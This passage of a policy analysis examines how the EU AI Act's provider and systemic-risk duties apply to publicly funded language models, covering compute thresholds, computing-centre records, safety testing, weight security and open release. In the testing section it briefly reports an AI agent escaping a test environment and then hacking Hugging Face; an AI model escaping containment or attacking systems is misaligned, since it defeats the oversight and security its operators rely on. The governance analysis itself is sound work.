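The European Commission has a stronger connection to this model than to those it funds through ordinary grants, because it set a minimum size and required the winner to release the model openly. Press coverage has also treated the project as the EU's own, as in Petryszyn (2026), titled *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT* ("The European Union wants to have its own ChatGPT"). This closer connection makes it easier to argue that the Commission "has a model developed", which would meet half of the definition.

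The other half depends on how the model is released. If Domyn publishes EUROPA under its own name or the consortium's, the Commission is only a funder. If the Commission published the model first, on its own platform and under an EU brand, it could become the provider of a model that it would also have to regulate.

The gigafactory regulation requires winning models from future competitions to be "made widely available" to public authorities, researchers and businesses, but it does not specify who has to distribute them. This leaves some room for EuroHPC JU to become the provider by distributing the models itself. EuroHPC JU could avoid this by having each winner release its own model first and then linking to it.

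### An agency that commissions a model

If a government agency pays a university to train a model and then releases the model under the agency's name, the agency is the provider and has the provider's duties, even if it employs no AI engineers. This follows from an example in the European Commission's guidelines, in which one organisation develops a model on behalf of another that places it on the market.

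The agency would then have the legal duties, while the university would have the training logs, the test results and the people who understand the model. If the contract required the university to deliver only the weights, the agency might be unable to answer basic questions about how the model was trained.

Two common practices could also make it unclear who the provider is. A university might upload the model to its own page before the agency's official launch, which would make the university the first to supply it. Or the two might release the model jointly, under both logos. EU data protection law has rules for "joint controllers", who share responsibility for personal data, but the AI Act has no equivalent for joint providers. In both situations, the agency would still more naturally count as the provider if it had commissioned the model, but the university could not be sure that it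 had no duties.

### A team that continues someone else's training

Many public projects will start from an existing open-weight model because doing so is much cheaper than training one from scratch. The European Commission treats a team that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

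If the team does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The table converts these limits into H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation.

| Original model | Original training compute | Compute at which the modifier becomes a provider | H100 GPU-hours |
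|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 770,000 |
| Apertus | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 million |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.9 million |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | – | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 million |
| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown | – | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 23,000 |

For the largest models, very few public projects would pass the test. EuroLingua-GPT's entire award of 8.8 million GPU-hours would have provided just under a third of Llama 3.1's compute. For a small model whose compute is unknown, a team could pass the test with less than half of a 50,000-hour Fast Lane allocation. Compute should rarely be unknown for open-weight models, since their developers usually publish the number of parameters and training tokens, which is enough to estimate it.

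For the largest models, the substitute values also make another team more likely to take on a provider's duties if the original developer keeps its training compute secret. If a model took 10^26 FLOP to train and its developer disclosed that, another team could spend up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP modifying it without becoming a provider. If the developer did not disclose the figure and the team could not estimate it, the limit would be a tenth of that, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

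A team whose changes to a systemic-risk model meet the test becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission. Its ordinary documentation, copyright and data-summary duties cover only those changes.

The one-third test leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Suppose EUROPA finished at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated university continued its training with another 2 × 10^24. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the university would have added compute equal to only 22% of the original, so it would not count as a provider under the test, and Domyn would have released a model below the threshold. The same could happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still designate the model, or decide that the change was significant despite the low percentage, since the test is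 only indicative.

None of this applies if the second team is working for the original provider. If a EUROPA partner did the extra training on Domyn's behalf, that training would be part of the same model's development, and Domyn would have to count all the compute. A partner that took a copy and continued training for its own purposes would be an outside modifier, even if it had helped build the original. The guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights to tell the two situations apart.

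### What if the provider has no legal personality, or dissolves?

A consortium without legal personality might still be a provider, because the definition includes any "other body". Enforcing the rules against it would be difficult, because it generally cannot sign contracts, own assets or pay a fine. The Commission would therefore have to pursue one or more of the partners, and each could argue that another was responsible.

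Routine compliance also requires an identifiable organisation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have to submit notifications and serious-incident reports through a secure EU platform. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's formal requests for information are more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. A consortium would struggle to answer one if nobody had the authority to reply for all its members.

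Dissolution is a bigger problem because a model can easily outlast its funding. OpenEuroLLM's grant lasts 36 months from 1 February 2025, so it should end in January 2028. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing and reducing the model's risks throughout its life, including while people are using it. People could still be downloading an open-weight model years after the project receives its last payment.

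If the coordinator, Charles University, is the provider, there will still be someone to contact in 2028, although the engineers on temporary contracts may have left and the project's computing time will have run out. If the consortium is the provider and dissolves, there may be no one responsible for the provider's duties.

The AI Act addresses a similar problem for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Member states must ensure that the authorities can still get the technical documentation if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. The Act has no matching rule for general-purpose models.

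### Which contract terms would settle the question?

The Commission will look at who developed and released the model, so the partners cannot choose a provider just by naming one in a contract. But they can use the contract to make those facts clear. The most useful term would name one lasting legal entity that controls the final weights, approves the release and publishes the model under its own name. The other partners would agree not to publish the model first.

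That entity also needs the right to information from the other partners. The European Union's July 2026 amendments include a good template, although it applies only when responsibility for a high-risk AI system passes to a new provider. The old provider must hand over the technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing. A research consortium could copy these terms and add records of the training data and compute, including any compute that partners used to generate synthetic data.

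A consortium with a systemic-risk model would also have to divide up the safety work if it signed the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective. The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A public project would therefore need to reserve computing time for safety tests run after its training allocation expires.

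The contract should also cover money and succession. Without an agreement to share fines, a coordinator could have to pay up to €15 million for another partner's mistake. The partners could set aside funds for the years after the grant and name a successor, such as ALT-EDIC in OpenEuroLLM's case, to take over the documents and duties. The Act has no procedure for transferring a provider's duties for general-purpose models, so it is uncertain whether the original provider could fully hand them over this way. It would be safer for a body that will outlast the grant to release the model in the first place.

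The EU already requires similar arrangements for gigafactories. Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, each gigafactory consortium must last at least five years and have a coordinator with the legal capacity to sign for it. If a site spans several countries, the consortium agreement must also divide liability between the organisations that host the site. These rules cover building and running the site, not the models that users train there.

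EuroHPC JU could ask every applicant for a very large allocation to name the model's future provider before training starts. This would add a few lines to the application form and would be much easier than working out who was responsible after 20 partners had trained and released a model.

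## Can a computing centre's usage records show that a run crossed the threshold?

Usage records alone usually can't show whether a run crossed the threshold. They include how many chips a project used and for how long, but not how much arithmetic went into the final model. A project that used between about 5 and 14 million H100 GPU-hours could plausibly be on either side of 10^25 FLOP. With fewer hours it almost certainly stayed below the threshold on that machine, and with more it probably crossed it, provided that most of the hours went into one model.

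The AI Act does not depend on these records. It makes the provider work out its own total and report it.

### What the provider has to report

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

Developers reserve their chips before training, so the European Commission, in its guidelines, expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run and to notify it if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. A provider with a lower estimate must keep tracking its compute, even after release, because further training could take the model over the threshold.

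In the notification, the provider gives its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it reached that figure. It can use any method, including the hardware and model-size formulas, if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions.

A 30% margin matters for public projects because the largest are close to the threshold. If the estimate is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. The whole range is below the threshold only if the estimate is under about 7.7 × 10^24. The guidelines do not explain what to do when the range includes 10^25, but they say that a provider may have to notify if it is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold. A team that expected to use 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be wise to contact the Commission before starting.

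A training run can also take less than two weeks. An expanded large-scale gigafactory could reach 10^25 FLOP in three to five days, and Solstice could in about one day. A team that decided partway through a run to train for longer could finish the model before the deadline for reporting it.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. In a centre's records, many of the activities that count would look like activities that don't.

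| Activity | Does it count? | Likely appearance in a centre's records |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Long jobs on many chips |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Shorter jobs, perhaps under another project |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Jobs that run a finished model |
| Training models whose weights the team merges into the final one | Yes | Separate training jobs, perhaps at another centre |
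| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Jobs that run a finished model |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No | Jobs that run a finished model |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No | Jobs of many kinds, including training |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | Long jobs on many chips |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No | Shorter training jobs |

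Distillation means training one model to imitate another, called the parent. Suppose a team uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a parent and 3 × 10^24 FLOP to distil it into a smaller model, including the compute for generating the parent's outputs. The project's records would total 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither model would have crossed the threshold.

The Commission also excludes some of the arithmetic within a training run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If a team recalculates all of them, the chips do about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, but only the six count. A run in which the chips did 1.3 × 10^25 operations would then have a legal total of about 9.8 × 10^24, so even a perfect count of the chips' operations could wrongly show that it crossed the threshold.

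In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended a narrower definition that leaves out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, so that companies that make such data are not treated differently from those that buy it. The Commission decided to count that compute if the data is private, so a team that follows the measuring guide in the study's annex could report too little compute.

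### What centres record

To run a large job on a shared supercomputer, users request a number of chips for a set time from a program called a scheduler, which starts the job when enough chips are free. Most EuroHPC machines use a scheduler called Slurm, while Aurora in the US uses one called PBS.

The scheduler logs who ran each job, for which project, on which part of the machine, and when it started and ended. The centre multiplies chips by hours and deducts the result from the project's allocation. Centres use these figures to manage access, so the total hours they record should be reliable.

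LUMI awards computing time in GPU-hours, but software treats the two halves of each of its AMD chips as separate GPUs. Confusing chips with halves could make an estimate of the compute wrong by a factor of two.

Some centres also record power draw. At an H100's maximum of 700 watts, 10 million GPU-hours would use 7 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling or the rest of the machine. Power records are a useful check on the reported GPU-hours but a poor measure of how many operations the chips performed, because a chip still uses a lot of power while it waits for data.

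Activity counters inside the chips are more informative because they can measure how much of the time the matrix-multiplication circuits are working, which is close to utilisation. Centres mainly use these counters to find faults and inefficient jobs, so they may not keep detailed readings for a whole training run. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can separate the utilisation of several programs sharing one chip, though a large training run would normally have its chips to itself.

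A scheduler log does not include the model's parameter count, the number of training tokens or the number format, so the centre would have to get those from the team.

### How much the hours can prove

Ten million H100-hours amount to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 25% utilisation and 1.4 × 10^25 at 40%. The total crosses the threshold at about 28% utilisation. A run of this size could realistically fall on either side of it, since Apertus appears to have achieved about 20% on Alps and Meta about 40% on its own cluster. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20–60%.

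The table shows the total for different numbers of hours, assuming 16-bit training and that all the hours went into one model.

| H100 GPU-hours | At 20% | At 25% | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 3.6 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 8.8 million (EuroLingua-GPT's award) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10 million | 7.1 × 10^24 | 8.9 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
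| 15 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |

Recorded GPU-hours are more useful for ruling projects out than for showing that a run crossed the threshold. Even at 100% utilisation, which no real run achieves, a project would need 2.8 million H100-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit, or 1.4 million in 8-bit. The great majority of a centre's users consume fewer hours than this, so the centre can rule them out.

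The quickest way to check the remaining projects is to ask for the model's size and number of training tokens. Suppose a team used 10 million H100-hours and released a dense model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training took only 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so utilisation would be 8% if the team used all its hours for pre-training. More likely, it spent most of them on something else. The centre would then need to find out whether those hours went to failed experiments or to generating private synthetic data, because only the latter counts towards the threshold.

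### What the records miss

A run can be split across projects or centres. Erben and colleagues describe this as a way for a commercial developer to evade oversight, but it is routine on public machines. OpenEuroLLM has time on four machines in four countries, and each centre's log covers only its own machine. EuroHPC JU could add up the time it granted, but for a full total it would also need records of any time the team got from national programmes or rented commercially.

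Training can also continue elsewhere after the public grant ends. If EUROPA crossed the threshold only while finishing its training on Domyn's own supercomputer, no public centre would have a record of it.

Large jobs are often not AI training. Erben and colleagues suggest that a commercial cloud customer who has tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network for a long time is probably training a large model. This indicator works less well at a supercomputing centre, where climate and physics simulations also need thousands of connected chips. Activity counters could help, because simulations typically use higher-precision arithmetic. But the counters could not distinguish a language model from a large AI weather model, which is too narrow for the rules to apply.

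A centre may also be unable to share its job logs without the user's consent or a legal order, because the logs contain users' names and can reveal a company's plans. The AI Act does not clearly provide for such an order. *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission demand documents and information from the model's provider but does not mention computing centres.

The Commission's powers to evaluate models are broader, but it also exercises them through the provider. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to a model's weights and the infrastructure hosting the model, including any access that the provider's employees have. A university that rents or borrows part of a supercomputer could share its own access but not the centre's internal records.

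The Commission could get around much of this by asking the provider for its job history. Users can normally export their own, and the centre could confirm that the export is complete. The provider would have good reason not to edit the history, because the Commission can fine it for supplying incorrect or misleading information. Erben and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for clouds, in which developers would voluntarily ask their supplier for usage data as proof of compliance.

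### When to notify, and how to check

Erben and colleagues conclude that a developer can be reasonably sure of crossing the threshold once it has fixed the model's configuration and committed the chips. Their estimates of when that happens are inconsistent, ranging from a few days to four weeks before training starts. They considered infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training, too early because the design is still uncertain, and the end of training too late for preventive oversight.

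They recommend a short notification at that point, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final. The first would include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the planned duration. A regulator could use these details to repeat the calculation, but would learn little about the model's risks because the model would not yet exist.

One recommended check on a declared total is to require two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's size and data. These can legitimately differ by a factor of two, so estimates of 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the same run would not be suspicious. The comparison therefore works well for catching a provider that reports a tenth of its real compute, but poorly for deciding whether a run near the threshold crossed it. It also cannot catch a provider that falsifies both estimates consistently.

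Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This would work for both declared and undeclared runs. But strong performance might only mean that the team had better data or methods, so it would be a reason to ask questions and would fall well short of proof.

To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must, and keeping a register of large computing clusters. The main difficulty is jurisdiction, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Most of this problem doesn't arise with EuroHPC's public machines, which are in Europe and whose sizes are known. Applicants for public time must also identify themselves and describe their projects. An undeclared run is much more likely in a gigafactory's commercial share or on a private cluster.

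### The gigafactories' yearly audit

The Council of the European Union's gigafactory regulation will create new records. By 31 January every year, each hosting entity must send EuroHPC JU's Governing Board an audit report and data on the use of the EU's access time, covering the previous financial year.

A large training run should be easy to spot in this data. If the EU had its maximum 17% share of a site with 25,000 H100s, it would have about 37 million GPU-hours a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 7.0 million GPU-hours, or 19% of that. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the run would use just under 5% of the EU's share, which is still a lot for one project.

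But the data would arrive too late to prevent anything. If the financial year matches the calendar year, a run in February 2029 might not appear in a report until January 2030, by which time the model could have been public for months. The regulation also does not require the host to record which models users trained or how much compute each one took.

The audit duty also covers only the EU's time. Participating countries must agree their own reporting and audit requirements with EuroHPC JU, and these could differ between countries. The yearly report does not have to cover the consortium's commercial time, which is at least two thirds of the site if public funding stays within the planned limits. A company could train a model above the threshold there without using any of the hours in the report.

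### An alert when a project gets its computing time

EuroHPC JU could get a much earlier warning by checking projects when it awards them time. The application form could ask for the model's planned size, the number of training tokens and any computing time from other sources. EuroHPC JU would then flag every award large enough to reach 10^25 FLOP at 60% utilisation, which is about 4.7 million H100-hours.

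Few projects would be affected. EuroLingua-GPT's award was well above that line, and EUROPA's probably is too. OpenEuroLLM's might be, depending on how its hours are divided between old and new chips. The normal limit for a Large Scale project on MareNostrum 5, 4.64 million hours, is just below it. In the gigafactories, the EU's maximum share of a newly opened medium-scale site would cover at most eight such awards a year.

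The warning could come months before training, since successful applicants for Extreme Scale access may wait up to half a year to start. A provider that won its computing time with a plan for a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model would also find it hard to claim later that it had not expected to cross the threshold.

Most alerts would probably be false alarms. EuroLingua-GPT planned to use part of its computing time for research, and OpenEuroLLM's known models are far too small for their training to reach 10^25 FLOP. Alerts would also miss a team that understated its plans or did most of its training elsewhere. They would still be worth having, because resolving a false alarm would take little more than an exchange of emails.

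Only the provider would have a clear duty to act on a warning from the usage records. The AI Act does not require EuroHPC JU or a computing centre to pass one on. Under Article 90, the Act's scientific panel can alert the AI Office, but it would first have to hear about the project. If the Commission learns of an unreported systemic-risk model, under Article 52 it "may" designate the model but does not have to.

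EUROPA is a good test of these arrangements. The European Commission chose the project, so it already has most of the information an alert would contain. It could ask Domyn for its compute estimate now and for updates during training.

For later projects, EuroHPC JU could make the alert a condition of access. Its Governing Board sets the terms for the EU's computing time at the gigafactories, so it could require large projects to let the centre share their usage records with the AI Office. Commercial customers' contracts would need a similar clause, which EuroHPC JU could try to secure through its hosting agreement with each consortium.

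## What safety duties follow, and who could carry them out?

The provider of a systemic-risk model has four extra duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. It must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware that holds it. A research team with money for specialists could do much of the testing itself, but it could not secure the model alone because the hosting entity controls the building, the network and the administrators' accounts.

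The duties stay with the provider, normally the university or company that releases the model, even if someone else does the work.

The Act states each duty only briefly. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would not reproach signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code. That year ended in August 2026, so the promise won't help EUROPA, which is due in 2027.

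The drafters did not have universities in mind. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, and gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. The Code allows less detailed work where the risks are smaller. It also allows simpler compliance for small companies, which could help a start-up, but a large university has far too many employees to qualify.

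| Duty | What it means under the Code | Who could do it in a public project |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Quick tests during training, a full assessment before release | Research team, with outside evaluators |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | A written safety framework and a decision on whether the risks are acceptable | Provider's management, advised by the team and evaluators |
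| Reporting serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days | Provider, with information from the host and users |
| Cybersecurity | Protection of unreleased weights and the hardware that holds them | Host and research team together |

### Testing the model

In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make a model do something dangerous, for example by rewording a request it has refused. Signatories of the Code run quick tests at points they choose in advance, such as each time training compute doubles, and carry out a full assessment before release. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main pre-training run, so the quick tests should begin during training.

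The research team is the obvious choice to run the quick tests, since it already has the model and the code. It is less likely to have the expertise for the full assessment. The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Few language-model groups employ a virologist or a professional hacker. The Code also generally calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

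Computing time for testing costs little compared with computing time for training. A dense model does about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^20 FLOP to write a billion tokens of test answers. At an assumed 10% utilisation, that takes about 2,250 H100-hours, or just under $7,000 at $3 an hour. A hundred times as much testing would take about 3% of the GPU-hours for a 10^25 FLOP training run.

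Some tests also need the host's help. Evaluators measure hacking ability by letting a model write and run its own code. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had first escaped a test environment. A team testing a similar agent on a public supercomputer would need the host to cut the test system off from the internet and from other users' projects.

### Assessing and reducing the risks

A signatory must write a safety framework covering how much risk it will accept, what protections it will add as the model becomes more capable, and who is responsible. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission and at least two weeks before release. Because the signatory has two weeks to notify, the framework may not be due for six weeks, and a short training run could be over by then.

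Writing the framework should not be very difficult, because AI companies have published many similar documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that every policy it studied set capability thresholds. The companies committed to testing whether their models were approaching those thresholds and to strengthening security if they were. A public project could borrow this structure.

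Following the framework is harder, because someone must be able to delay or stop the release. The research team is poorly placed to make that decision, since its grant and publications may depend on releasing the model. A university's management could decide instead, on the advice of the team and the outside evaluators.

The team would still do most of the work to reduce the risks. If it plans to release the weights, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is probably more durable than teaching the model to refuse requests, because people who download the weights can often undo the refusal training. The team would have to filter the data before pre-training starts.

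### Reporting serious incidents

Under the Code, a provider has two days to make a first report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A research group that checks its inbox only on weekdays could miss the two-day deadline over a weekend, so the provider needs someone on call.

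The host would often be the first to notice a theft. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires the organisations it covers to warn national authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. But that warning does not go to the AI Office, and the provider might hear of the theft late unless its contract with the host requires prompt notice.

### Protecting the weights on a shared machine

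A model's weights are ordinary files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The US research organisation RAND therefore treats them as an AI developer's most valuable asset. At 16-bit precision, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy them in 11 minutes. The gigafactory tender specifies outside connections about 500 to 1,000 times as fast, though no single user would normally get all of that capacity.

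A company that trains on its own cluster can allow only its employees and contractors to use it. On a public supercomputer, many unrelated projects share the storage and network, and their members log in from their own universities. A consortium's staff may be spread over a dozen countries, and the host's administrators can usually read any file. In May 2020, several European centres, including those in Jülich and Edinburgh, took supercomputers offline after attackers broke in with stolen logins.

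The Act's cybersecurity duty also covers the model's physical infrastructure, even if the provider only borrows it. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the Code, a signatory must first decide which attackers it wants to keep out. It must then put suitable protections around unreleased weights and the interfaces to them, take precautions against insiders, and check that the security works. A university that borrows a supercomputer could write a good security plan but be unable to confirm who has keys to the machine room.

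The industry's own advice suggests some ways to divide the work. In *Foundational Security Practices*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends giving people only the access they need and requiring at least two administrators to approve sensitive operations. On a shared machine, requiring two approvals would stop a single employee of the host from copying the model's weights. The table shows one reasonable division.

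| Task | Host | Research team |
|---|---|---|
| Building and machine room | Controls entry | Receives evidence of the controls |
| Network | Separates the project from other users | Specifies which connections it needs |
| Administrator access | Requires two people for sensitive operations | Approves any access to the weights |
| Encryption | Provides secure hardware | Holds the keys |
| User accounts | Enforces strong login checks | Decides who can read the weights, and removes leavers |
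| Copying of large files | Records it and raises alarms | Investigates |
| Staff checks | Checks its own staff | Each partner checks its own staff |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts leading AI companies at roughly the third of RAND's five security levels. That level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, but not attackers with greater resources, so it might not stop a foreign intelligence service. A public supercomputing centre that serves hundreds of outside projects would struggle to reach even that level.

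Two limits in the Code reduce the problem for most current projects. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. For other models, the commitment lasts only until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. EUROPA would probably qualify for the exemption, because Meta trained its open-weight Llama 3.1 with far more compute than EUROPA's grant provides. Weight security matters much more for a run near 10^26 FLOP, which could produce a more capable model than any available for download.

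A team cannot be sure how capable its model will be until it has trained and tested it, so it would be unwise to rely on the exemption from the start. The team also has good reason to protect the weights even if it plans to release them. The final tests might reveal a serious danger, and the team could not withhold the model if someone had already stolen it.

### What the gigafactory call requires on security

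The gigafactories should be better suited to this work than ordinary academic machines. EuroHPC JU's tender requires bidders to be certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or to have a dated plan for certification. EuroHPC JU will also assess their compliance with NIS2, their protection of logs against tampering, and their use of confidential computing, which protects data while the chips are processing it.

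The most useful requirement is for separate environments for sensitive work, with their own user accounts, encryption keys and monitoring. Some could have no outside network connection. The tender's examples of sensitive work are health, finance, the public sector and defence, so a team training a large language model might have to ask for a separate environment. The host must also try to give exceptionally large training runs a single, undivided block of chips when public funders need one. This provision is meant to increase speed, but it could also help with safety because a separate block is easier to isolate.

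Security has only a small effect on which bids win. A single criterion covers security, user support and other services, and it is worth 15 of the 100 technical points, or 6% of the score in the first part of the evaluation. But EuroHPC JU will reject any bid that gets fewer than 9 of those 15 points.

The tender also splits responsibility when a cloud company rents part of a site. The host must prevent leaks from the underlying infrastructure, while the cloud company handles data governance in its own section. A developer renting from that company would therefore depend on both to protect its weights.

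### What the public governance body approves

The public governance body at each gigafactory represents the site's public funders. EuroHPC JU's preliminary plan in June gave one seat to the Commission and one to each national contracting authority. The body must approve sensitive access by non-EU users, significant changes of strategic purpose, and substantial changes to the site's structure or control. Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, substantial changes to structure or control include a new ultimate owner, a move of critical assets out of the EU and a major refinancing.

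None of these approvals concerns the safety of a training run, so a European company could normally train a 10^26 FLOP model without the body's approval. The body will also monitor which types of users have access and how the site screens them, and it can suggest further checks. But a reputable university can pass this screening and still train a dangerous model or store it carelessly.

A duty to inform the body would be more useful than a veto over training runs. The AI Office already supervises the models, and representatives chosen to oversee a site's finances and ownership may know little about AI safety. The regulation requires each hosting agreement to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny" of the site to protect EU security. EuroHPC JU could use that provision to require notice of very large runs, along with a plan for protecting the weights.

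### Duties that outlast the grant

The European Commission expects providers to continue safety work for as long as a model is in use, but research grants typically last only three or four years. The Code requires signatories to review their safety framework at least every 12 months and keep records for ten years after a model's release. It also generally requires a new report on a provider's most capable model every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed. This reporting requirement stops applying to a company's older models as it releases better ones, but it would continue to apply to a university's model if the university never trained another large one.

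Public computing time lasts longer than most grants, but it could still end before a provider's duty to keep records does. Under the terms in EuroHPC JU's June slides, the gigafactories' framework contracts run for 78 months, and individual purchases can run for up to 24 months more. If the parties sign in early 2027, the last public time would end in about 2035. A provider that released a model in 2029 would have to keep its records until 2039.

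The yearly work should shrink as the model becomes outdated, because the measures only have to be proportionate to the risk. Eventually, the provider might need little more than a monitored contact address, an archive and someone able to assess a new incident. This would cost little, but a research group with no remaining staff could not do it.

### How to pay for the work and divide it

The simplest remedy is to include safety costs in the grant. Ten specialists at an assumed €100,000 a year each would cost €3 million over three years, or 12% of the €25 million maximum in the call that appears to have funded OpenEuroLLM. The real cost could be higher. The Code's drafters said the UK AI Security Institute hired successfully partly because it paid well above normal government rates, and most universities would struggle to match that pay. The grant would cover safety work before release, but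 the funder would have to set some of the money aside for work in later years.

A shared public evaluation service would use scarce specialists more efficiently. Only a few public projects are likely to approach the threshold at a time, so a permanent team could test all their models and keep testing them after the grants end. The Code encourages providers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. EuroHPC JU plans to use 40–50% of the public computing time it first buys at the gigafactories for ready-made AI services, including safety filters and tools for auditing compliance with the AI Act. These services are mainly for public bodies and small companies that use AI, but a shared evaluation service could build on them.

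The AI Office would be the wrong body to run such a service, because it would later have to judge the evaluations as a regulator. It is also short of staff. The drafters wanted its safety unit to have 100 people, and its evaluation unit had 36 shortly before enforcement began. An independent public institute would be better, though the provider would still have to decide what to do about the results.

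Neither remedy gives the research team control over the building or the network, so the host's contract has to assign the security tasks, require prompt warning of a breach and let an outside auditor check the work. This would be the cheapest remedy and the most urgent, since the weights are at risk as soon as the first checkpoint is saved. EuroHPC JU uses a template hosting agreement for its AI factories, and its Governing Board must approve any deviation for new hosts. Adding the terms to the template once would therefore be easier than having each project negotiate its own. At the gigafactories, the Board could also make an agreed security plan a condition of access.

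## Can a publicly funded model be withheld from open release?

A team that decides its publicly funded model is too dangerous to publish can normally withhold the weights without breaking its funding terms, because the usual conditions on public research money cover papers and data. The main exception is the EU's frontier-model competition, which requires the winner to release its model's weights. If that model turned out to be dangerous, the AI Act's safety duties should override this requirement, but the announced terms include no procedure for that case.

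The conflict arises because publication is permanent. A funder that wants the public to benefit has good reason to ask for early release. But the provider's safety duties continue after release, and it loses most of its ability to fulfil them once anyone can download the weights.

| Rule | Does it cover weights? | Does it have a safety exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12b(11), free EU computing time for "open-frontier" projects | Yes, in effect | None, but also no deadline for release |
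| Terms of the EU's frontier-model competition | Yes, explicitly | None announced, but the winner must comply with the AI Act |
| Horizon Europe, open access to papers | No | Not needed |
| Horizon Europe, open data | Probably not | Yes |
| Horizon Europe, general duty to share results | Yes | Yes, for security rules and legitimate interests |
| Ordinary free time on EuroHPC machines | No | Not needed |
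| US Department of Energy's public-access plan | Probably not | Yes, for data |
| Genesis Mission order | Yes, but it imposes no duty to publish | Not needed |

### Free computing time for open models

The strictest EU rule is Article 12b(11) of the gigafactory regulation, which allows EuroHPC JU to give free access time to European projects that develop "open-frontier" AI models and win an EU-wide competition. Under the Council of the European Union's text, these models "shall be made widely available" to public authorities across Europe and to the European scientific and business communities.

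The paragraph is about the model itself, so publishing a paper would not be enough. But the paragraph does not mention weights or a licence, and the regulation does not define "open-frontier". A developer could argue that it complies by running the model on its own servers for any European ministry, laboratory or company that applies. The best argument against that reading is the word "open", which people in the field normally use for models whose weights they can at least download.

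The competition that EUROPA won has clearer terms. According to CINECA, they require both open weights and compliance with the AI Act, so a developer can meet them only if its model proves safe enough to publish.

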